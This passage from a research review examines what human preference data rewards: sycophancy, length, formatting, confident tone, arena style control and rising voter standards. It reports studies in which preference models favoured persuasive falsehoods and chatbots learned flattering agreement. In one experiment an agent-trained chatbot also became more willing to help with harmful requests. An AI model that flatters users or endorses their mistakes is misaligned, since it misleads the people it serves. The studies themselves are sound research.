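The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, and moved the weights away from zero only as far as the data justified.

Using the 23 labels, the regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, other things equal. A 6-point effect turns an even choice into 56 to 44, about the same lean as in the muscle example above. Matching the user's views had one of the strongest effects, and truthfulness also helped. When the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time, or one feature at a time, matching the user's views stayed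 near the top, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect.

Errors in GPT-4's labels could affect the findings. The researchers checked some labels by hand and got similar results with labels from Claude 2, but a language model that rates an answer highly may credit it with several good qualities at once, and both models could share that bias. The features included concision and thoroughness, but not word count.

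A more serious problem is that "matching the user's views" includes answers that aren't sycophantic. If a user mentions being vegetarian and gets a vegetarian recipe, the answer matches their preferences without being sycophantic. The regression adjusts for truthfulness, but it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues went back to the same collection with a grader that first decides whether the user's claim is valid and then places each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In 18,060 comparisons, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. That is a gap of 10.6 points. In Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries, the gap was 1.5 points. The gaps also depended on what the user had claimed:

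| User's claim | Gap in Anthropic's data | Gap in Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Mistaken, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | −2.3 |

A good part of the lean towards agreement in Anthropic's data comes from cases where agreeing was right. The gap in that data also shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high. The grader is a language model, but it matched the majority label of three human judges on 275 of 299 test items, and two other graders gave results in the same overall direction. An 8% error rate can't plausibly produce a gap of 15 points, though it could well distort a gap of 3.

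This weakens the claim that annotators like flattery and chatbots learn it from them, but the data may still contribute to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, annotators can have good reasons to prefer agreement, yet a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score agreement highly in general. The reward model could then favour agreement with mistaken claims more than the annotators did.

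### Convincing wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also tested choices in cases where the truth was known. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had three possible answers: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that an Anthropic preference model scored highest.

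The preference model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments, scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure overstates the problem, because the bare correction gave no reasons while the falsehood was the best of thousands of drafts, so much of the 95% could reflect a preference for detail and polish. When the alternative was the explained correction, the model usually scored the truth higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true (such as that the sun looks yellow from space), the preference model still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

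Crowd workers showed a similar pattern. For each pair, five workers without internet access chose between a persuasive falsehood and a correction with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The crowd workers were not the people who held the beliefs, so the experiment tested whether a well-written falsehood can fool a stranger. It provides little evidence about whether people enjoy being agreed with. The workers' mistakes fit the second of the two reasons Shapira and colleagues suggested: raters hold the same false belief or can't tell which answer is right. The answer key may also contain errors. One researcher used web searches and GPT-4 to check the misconceptions that GPT-4 had generated, and the team accepts that a few may be true. The hardest group includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical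 thinking, which a reasonable person could defend. Errors in the key are most likely in that group, where people also did worst.

### What optimisation did to sycophancy

If annotators' choices were the main cause of sycophancy, optimising against a preference model trained on them should make it worse. Sharma and colleagues tracked three measures:

- feedback sycophancy, where comments on a text become kinder or harsher to suit the user's stated opinion of it
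- answer sycophancy, where the accuracy of answers shifts with the user's suggestion
- mimicry, where the assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

Optimizing against preference models had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling, which used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. When an older 52-billion-parameter model was trained against a different preference model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, and mimicry showed no clear trend.

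Mimicry therefore fell in one test and rose in another, even though both used the same preference model. This is consistent with the covariance formula in the previous section, which implies that a reward's effect depends on which answers the starting model produces and which other traits correlate with a high score. The assistants were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

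The researchers also added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. When the same preference model scored answers with this exchange included, best-of-N sampling consistently chose less sycophantic ones than it did with the ordinary score. The model already had the information needed to pick a more truthful answer, but its ordinary score gave that information too little weight.

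In a harsher test, the team drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The Claude 2 preference model reduced sycophancy by choosing among them. But on the hardest misconceptions, its top choice still endorsed the falsehood about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always prefers a truthful answer.

### Length

Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that much of the gain in reward from RLHF on three datasets came from longer answers. They also found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement in quality ratings.

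The preference for longer answers is strong in MultiPref, a newer public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) dropped the ties and looked at judgments in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer answer won 73% of them. This share barely changed when the threshold was two or three times the length.

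This is far more than the 6 points in Sharma and colleagues' regression, but that regression held 22 other features constant, while 2.7 to 1 is a raw count that also reflects any good reasons annotators had for choosing the longer answer. The datasets may also differ. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found only weak effects in Anthropic's pairs for length and other simple features taken one at a time, although the combinations mattered.

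More votes of the same kind can't settle how much of the 2.7 to 1 is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove this with a small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose annotator k compares a long answer with a short one. The log-odds of choosing the long one are

difference in other qualities + a + θₖ

where a is what the extra length is really worth and θₖ is the annotator's bias towards it. Add 0.5 to a and subtract 0.5 from every annotator's θ, and every predicted choice stays exactly the same. The votes can establish that one annotator favours length more than another does, because the difference between their θs is fixed. They can't establish whether annotators as a group overvalue it. Ferrara and colleagues suggest adding some judgments from people already known to be unbiased, which would fix the level, if anyone could find such people.

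A chatbot trained on annotators' choices learns their preference for longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues trained two models on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation. The smaller model's average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the larger model's from 310 to 378.

To learn more from annotators' choices, researchers have to vary the answers themselves. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions about depth, precision, completeness and similar criteria. The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have picked the higher level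 almost every time.

The team then reversed the length difference by keeping each better answer and having the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by the same margin. If the better answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the rewrite was 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the original pairs, judged 300 of the altered ones. The better answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

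Yang and colleagues split this result with a simple model. Let L be the part of the advantage that goes with length and Q the rest:

share before = 50% + Q + L
share after = 50% + Q − L

Solving gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. With twelve judges, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

The reversal is much better evidence than a correlation, because the same people judged the same top-level answers with the length order flipped. It still doesn't isolate a bias towards length, because a rewritten answer with 600 extra words may contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to like it more. The model also depends on the assumption that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. In the original pairs, the lawyers didn't favour the longer answer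 more strongly when the difference in length was bigger, which doesn't fit well with a simple taste for length. They may have responded to which answer was longer and hardly at all to how much longer it was. The median comparison took under two minutes, which is a short time for two legal documents.

This doesn't make comparisons worse than scoring answers one at a time. When the same pool of lawyers scored answers individually against an expert checklist, the higher-level answer received the better score only 54.2% of the time. Some of the advantage of comparisons may come from answer length.

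### Formatting

MultiPref annotators favoured Markdown, the markup behind headings, bullet points and bold text, about as strongly as they favoured longer answers. When only one of the two answers contained Markdown, they chose that answer 2.7 times as often as the other. Ferrara and colleagues did not hold length constant when they calculated this ratio, and formatted answers are often long, so the two preferences probably overlap.

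Preferences that were equally strong in the data didn't change the chatbot's behaviour equally. Training added 96 tokens to the smaller model's answers but changed its use of Markdown by less than the variation between training runs. The model had still learned the preference for Markdown, though a developer who only counted bullet points in its output would have missed it. The scores implied by its probabilities predicted annotators' choices better on pairs that differed in Markdown than on pairs that didn't.

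Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features that distinguish answers from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then breaks these differences into 32 recurring features, about four of which are active in any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates its effect on the choice, holding the difference in word count constant. Across seven datasets, these features captured about two-thirds of what a reward model trained on the full text could predict. Where annotators had written down their reasons, 60% of the explanations matched an active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

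The method also shows that annotators can only express a preference about something that differs between the two answers, which limits all such studies. PRISM, another public dataset, sampled answers from 21 models, and its pairs vary a lot in tone, style and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with different values, so the style hardly varies. If a study of Community Alignment found no taste for bullet points, that could mean that people were never offered the choice. Movva and colleagues' clearest length-adjusted effect for Markdown, 19 points, comes from public arena votes.

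Formatting would be easier to isolate than length. A researcher can remove the heading and bold formatting from an answer without changing a word, show people both versions, and attribute any preference to the layout. But that preference may be sound, since numbered steps help someone following a recipe. To find out, the test would also have to check whether people used the formatted answer better, or whether they chose bullet points even where they get in the way, as in a condolence letter.

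### Confident and upbeat tone

In Sharma and colleagues' checks, authoritativeness was the only feature that sometimes predicted annotators' choices better than agreement with the user did. Their instructions to GPT-4 described authoritative answers as confident or forceful in a way that "may not adequately express nuance". Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same Anthropic data: at equal length, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly won 14 percentage points less often.

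That feature, however, covers both useful hedged answers, such as "I'm not certain, but probably B", and replies that change the subject, which annotators are right to mark down. The direction of the effect also depends on the topic. In PRISM, where many conversations concern controversial issues, answers that asserted a definite opinion won 8 points less often than neutral ones, and answers that declined to give any opinion won 14 points less often. In Community Alignment, making a recommendation depend on the user's circumstances changed the outcome by about 1 point.

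Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo used a stronger design in 2023. They had models write more and less assertive answers, then asked annotators to mark errors. The annotators were less likely to spot factual errors in the assertive answers. Tone doesn't change whether an answer contains an error, so this is hard to explain as good judgement. The result also suggests that asking annotators to focus on accuracy won't fully solve the problem, because tone affects how accurate an answer seems.

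In Community Alignment, answers that framed things positively and left out criticism won 12 points more often at equal length. The same dataset's annotators leaned slightly against answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims. People can apparently reject open agreement with a bad idea and still reward a reply that leaves out criticism, and a test that only measures agreement would miss this preference.

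All the regressions here show association, not causation. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this about their own, and add that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. If annotators choose confident answers only because those answers tend to be correct, a reward model may still give higher scores for confidence itself, and a chatbot can learn to sound confident much more easily than it can learn to be correct.

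### How stable the choices are

A recorded choice often isn't a person's settled view, though all of the above treats it as one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

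| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The difference between strong and slight preferences is unsurprising, but with 75 comparisons from ten people it could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching from a preference to a tie counted as a change, so some of the 32% weren't reversals. However, the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, which should have made the choices easier to repeat than usual.

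To estimate roughly what instability of this size would do, suppose each person has a steady preference in every pair and, when asked twice, reports it correctly with probability p each time, with no ties. The two reports agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. One recorded choice in five would then go against the person's steady preference. If 60% of people steadily preferred agreeable answers, only 56% of recorded choices would favour them, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Random errors make a bias look smaller than it is, so the modest effects in these datasets may understate what people consistently like.

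Annotators' mistakes needn't be random, though. Someone who can't decide between two answers may choose whichever is longer or sounds more confident, and most of this bias would then be in the close calls. No study here tests that directly, but a simple test would be to check whether length and tone predict slight preferences better than strong ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the strong preferences for building and testing its own reward model, which left 291 of the 821 usable judgments.

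## What public votes on anonymous models reward

Voters in a public arena are unpaid, write their own prompts, and get no guidelines from a developer. Their votes show which answers people choose when nobody has told them what makes one better.

The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS, and now belongs to a company called Arena. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, and publishes most of its data.

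These votes are also used to train models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company may share conversations with model developers, who also test unreleased models on the site under code names. Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with reward models based on millions of votes (Arena, *Product Changelog*). Compar:IA's operators surveyed people who had requested its data, and 8 of the 25 who replied had used it to train models (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*).

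### From votes to a ranking

The site picks two anonymous models for each comparison, or battle. Chatbot Arena gave visitors four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, then picks new models for the next prompt. Votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking. The site also discards conversations in which the user tries to identify a model, for instance by asking its name, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

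Arenas use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into a single score β for each model, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately. The log-odds that model A beats model B are βA − βB. Arenas then rescale the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted the ratings in *RSI Arena* the same way Arena does. They counted both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, so their ranking doesn't show whether voters liked both answers or neither.

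### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS was trying to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the regression that produces the ranking:

log-odds that A wins = (βA − βB) + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is that feature's weight. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, (A − B)/(A + B), so that a gap of 20 words counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. It then standardised the results, so that γ gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

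Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of their battles. The log-odds are 0.41, which puts X about 70 points ahead. If X's answers typically contain one standard deviation more bold text than Y's, and bold text has a γ of 0.174, that difference accounts for about 30 of those points. Without it, X's lead falls to about 40 points, and the formula predicts that X would win only 56% of battles in which both answers had the same amount of bold text.

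The regression can estimate γ separately from the models' scores because each model's formatting varies from answer to answer. If X does better against Y when X's answer has more bold text than usual, the regression attributes some of X's wins to bold text. If no model ever varied its formatting, the regression couldn't separate the effect of formatting from the models' scores.

When LMSYS controlled for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in its rankings, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A weight of 0.249 turns an even contest into about 56 to 44 in favour of the longer answer.

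Style control began as an option and has been the default view of Arena's ranking since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. But in August 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, went back to unadjusted scores for models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently.

### Tone and emoji

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extended the method to tone and emoji. A language model sorted chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But when the regression also accounted for each reply's model, length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.03, against 0.24 for length. The number of emoji had almost no effect. Most of the advantage of very positive replies therefore probably came from the models that wrote them or from their length and formatting.

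Even so, the adjustment lowered Grok-3, along with the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7, whose tone was more neutral.

Tone is also hard to separate from correctness. LMArena's example of a mildly negative reply quibbles with the user's wording and then gets a simple puzzle wrong, so a voter could reject it without caring about the tone. Its example of a very negative reply correctly but bluntly tells the user that their question is nonsensical. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which doesn't fit a simple preference for cheerful replies.

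### What French voters chose

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the most detailed analysis of style in arena votes, covers 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA in which one answer won. It measures features of language as well as the usual length and formatting, using only the text that the voter could see when voting. The table shows the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

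| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

A 19% increase in the odds turns an even contest into 54 to 46, and an 11% increase turns it into 53 to 47. These preferences are about as small as the 55% preference in the muscle example, which training could still amplify.

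The estimates shrink from left to right because the features occur together. A long answer usually has more headings, bullet points and bold text, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. The regression has to separate these effects, and the resulting estimates aren't very stable. In the two rounds of voting that Huang and colleagues ran a few days apart, the weight of bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01, while the weight of length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. Both rounds were small, with about 800 and 1,100 usable votes, but the same problem appears in LMSYS's much larger sample, where the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when length was left out. The votes are good evidence that people choose long, formatted answers, but much weaker evidence about which of these features they like.

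Vocabulary variety is easier to separate from the rest because it has almost no correlation with length. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by sliding a 50-word window through each answer and averaging the share of different words in the window, so a passage with 40 different words out of 50 scores 0.8. The effect remained when they removed grammatical words such as "the" (+11.7%) and capitalised words, a rough way of excluding names (+13.3%). But it may still reflect something other than a taste for varied prose, because an answer full of precise technical terms also scores highly.

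The same regression without the models' identities gives much larger figures, 29% for bold text and 32% for vocabulary variety. A good part of the raw pattern therefore arises because popular models happen to write this way.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no detectable effect of position. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time. This average could hide some voters who always click A and others who always click B, but such habits would mostly add noise to the ranking rather than favour any model.

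Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full regression, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one prompt, but 3.1% when they voted after several. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Bold text may matter less in longer conversations because people who have seen a chatbot handle a follow-up question have more than layout to judge it by. But voters chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or been more careful readers from the start. About 89% of the votes came after a single prompt, so the overall figures mostly describe first impressions.

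### Style is partly substance

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and a small Mistral model from 9th to 33rd. The scores before and after the formatting adjustment still had a correlation of 0.985. Many models have nearly equal scores, so a small correction can move a model past twenty others.

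Adjusting the ranking for style doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of ability. If style were merely a distraction, the adjustment should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't involve votes, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no improvement on seven such tests. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation with the ranking was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, though never by a statistically clear amount.

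One explanation is that better models also organise their answers better. If more capable models are better at choosing which words to bold, a regression that controls for bold text also removes some of the effect of their skill. The results by task fit this idea. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests, so voters seem to have liked them where they were useful. Bold text had no clear effect in translations, where there is rarely a reason for it. These results are rough, because the researchers sorted prompts into tasks by keywords and didn't check the sorting.

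The benchmark comparison is also weak evidence against style control. It covers 10 to 38 models per test, and the Epoch index lacks some of the models that moved most on the live site, including GPT-5.3. Benchmarks also mostly score correct answers to difficult questions, whereas someone in an arena may want a recipe or a cover letter, for which layout and phrasing also matter.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings both with and without style control, which seems right. If a model ranks far higher without style control, whether it deserves the higher position depends on whether its formatting helps readers, and the votes don't show that. Developers who train on the votes have the same problem, because a reward model can't learn to distinguish useful bold text from decorative bold text unless the comparisons reflect the difference.

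### Training on arena votes

Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. Visitors compared these chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 before style control, but the two were nearly level after it, at 1,094 and 1,095.

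Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. In a second round of voting, eight of the ten narrowed the style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's chatbot. The chatbot that gained the most had its median answer grow from 61 to 508 tokens. It had ranked last with answers that were often too short to be useful, so the extra length was probably a real improvement.

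The votes didn't push every chatbot towards longer answers. The best one cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place, and another gained 98 points while its answers stayed almost the same length. Changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores. One chatbot gained 68 points with voters, but its score on a test of how much it helps with harmful requests also rose, from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents could also use other data, so the votes may not have caused this.

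### Response speed and skimming

Style control can only adjust for features that someone has measured. Termignon and colleagues, who run Compar:IA, warn that a model may lose votes for responding slowly even if its answer is just as good, because people may take speed as a sign of fluency or reliability.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives evidence for the opposite. Scale AI, a data company, occasionally shows users of its own chat application a second answer from another model and asks which they prefer. When it added loading time to its style control, a regression that also includes length and formatting, slower answers did better. The company suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Slow models may instead have written better answers to difficult prompts, which a single score per model can't fully capture. Both explanations could be right,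 since users may accept a wait for a tax question that would irritate them for a joke.

Termignon and colleagues also suspect that some voters don't read both answers and go by length, tone or formatting instead. Skimming would explain why conspicuous features such as bold text win votes. Huang and colleagues tried to exclude skimmed votes by counting only those cast after enough time to read both answers. This and other checks removed 394 of 1,685 votes in the first round. The longer answer still won 72% of the remaining decisive votes, so skimming can't be the only reason people choose long answers.

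They also included battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters chose the other answer in 100 of 102. That rules out random clicking but not skimming, because a glance is enough to spot an off-topic answer.

### Voters became harder to please

Besides choosing the answer they prefer, voters can click "both are bad" to say that neither is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these votes to test whether people's standards change. Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse, but such complaints can't show whether the chatbot or the user changed, because companies do change models without changing the product name.

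Chen and colleagues therefore used only models that stayed the same, either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or models with fixed, public weights. From May 2023 to August 2024, Chatbot Arena collected 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models. The researchers gave each of the 2,231 pairs its own baseline and estimated how votes moved around it over time, so that a change in the mix of models on the site couldn't produce a trend.

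For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. Few pairs lasted the whole time, so the trend comes from many overlapping pairs. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

People's preferences between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month), while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. If voters had simply become careless that year, the stronger model's share should have drifted towards 50%. That share did fall in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and few models.

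Two voters can agree about which answer is better but disagree about whether either is acceptable, if they have different thresholds. Suppose both voters rate one answer 6 and the other 5. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the better one, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. Closer reading would have the same effect as a higher threshold, because a voter who notices more flaws gives both answers lower marks. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether voters who reject both answers have higher thresholds or read more closely.

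Neither harder prompts nor changes to the website accounted for the trend. It remained after the researchers adjusted for language, subject and difficulty, and was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts in single-turn conversations. However, the log contains no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical prompts.

Individual voters became harsher over time, so the arrival of fussier people does not explain all of the rise in "both are bad" votes. Among voters who returned over at least a month, the same voter's "both are bad" share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though that estimate uses only 11,642 votes. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The site recognises voters by network address, so some "voters" are probably households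 or classrooms.

Chen and colleagues think people got used to better AI. The average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against the average one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). This explanation fits the newcomers, who could have used better chatbots elsewhere. But the models improved at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. Voters were no harsher after seeing a strong model in their previous battle, so any adjustment of standards must be gradual.

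### Removing the drift with frozen models

If voters' standards rise for all models, a developer can measure the rise on some models and subtract it from the results for others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 7 points over several months on pairs that include a given model, and by 6.5 points on pairs of other, frozen models. Only the remaining half point could be due to the model itself.

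Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models with many votes. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting worse though none had changed, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, so the method removes most of the drift but is not exact for every model.

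Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also judging whether an answer is good enough, so the same drift may affect these ratings. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues studied arena votes, but they warn that labels marking an answer as acceptable mean different things in different years, and that pooling them mixes standards.

A user signal model's scores could reflect when an answer was given rather than how good it was. If a chatbot used many emoji in January and few in June, its answers were otherwise equally good, and users had become harder to please by June, January's answers would have received more thumbs-up. A model trained on both months could then learn to associate emoji with approval. Preference pairs largely avoid this problem because the same person judges both answers at the same time.

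Comparing this month's thumbs-up rate with last year's can confuse a change in the model with a change in how users rate it. A developer could separate the two by continuing to serve an unchanged version to a random group of users and comparing ratings from the same days, as an A/B test already does for two versions of a model.

The effect could be much larger or smaller in ordinary products. Arena voters see many models and visit in order to compare them, while someone who uses a single chatbot may have steadier expectations.

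### Who votes

Arena argues that its votes are high-quality because voters are unpaid and take part out of genuine interest. Relying on unpaid volunteers probably reduces careless clicking, but it also limits the voters to people who find comparing chatbots interesting. Termignon and colleagues expect Compar:IA's voters to be more interested in AI and digital tools than the general public. Schools and universities use Compar:IA widely, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026.

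Compar:IA doesn't require accounts or ask about age, education or occupation, which makes it easy to take part but impossible to reweight the votes to match the French population. The published votes also carry no user identifier. If one enthusiast votes a hundred times, or thirty students in a class try the same prompt, anyone analysing the data will count each vote as an independent opinion. Collecting more votes measures voters' preferences more precisely but doesn't make the voters more representative.

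In Scale AI's 2025 report, 88.6% of users had a college degree, the median age was 31, and about a third lived in Asia. Users who made fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the total, so a few heavy users didn't dominate. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' sample. Dropping those voters barely changed the drift, but the same may not be true of preferences in style.

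The prompts, like the voters, are not a representative sample. Compar:IA may publish any conversation, so users have good reason to keep work documents, medical details and other private matters out of their prompts. Termignon and colleagues also think that people who come to test models write shorter and simpler prompts than people with a task to finish. Arena votes are therefore good evidence of which answer makes a better first impression on interested, mostly anonymous volunteers, but much weaker evidence of what people want from a chatbot after a month of daily use or when asking something they wouldn't ask in public.

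## Controlled experiments on what people like and what models learn from it

Annotators' choices and arena votes record which answer people liked, but not whether it benefited anyone. Liking an answer here means rating it highly, enjoying it or wanting more like it, while benefiting means ending up better off, for instance with truer beliefs, a finished task or a repaired friendship. The two usually coincide, since people prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. To find out where they differ, some researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that vary in agreeableness and measure liking and benefit separately. Others train a model on approval and check whether its answers improve.

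### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how people respond to being told they were right in a dispute. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

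The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after an endorsing reply than after a disapproving one.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Rated quality | Would return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying stated author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
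| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The replies people rated higher also left them more confident and less inclined to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. The agreeable chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

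A warm, human-like tone swayed people's judgement no more than a machine-like one, so making a chatbot sound less warm probably wouldn't solve the problem alone. Telling people that a human had written the reply raised their opinion of it but made no detectable difference to how much it swayed them. Participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", and people who believe that have little reason to discount its advice or give it a thumbs-down.

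The experiments differ in how clearly they show harm. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict provides an outside standard, though it reflects only one online community. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been right, so a participant who felt less need to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. All three experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, so part of the difference could come from disapproval making people more contrite, rather than endorsement making them more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as tacit agreement.

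### A neutral comparison and three weeks of use

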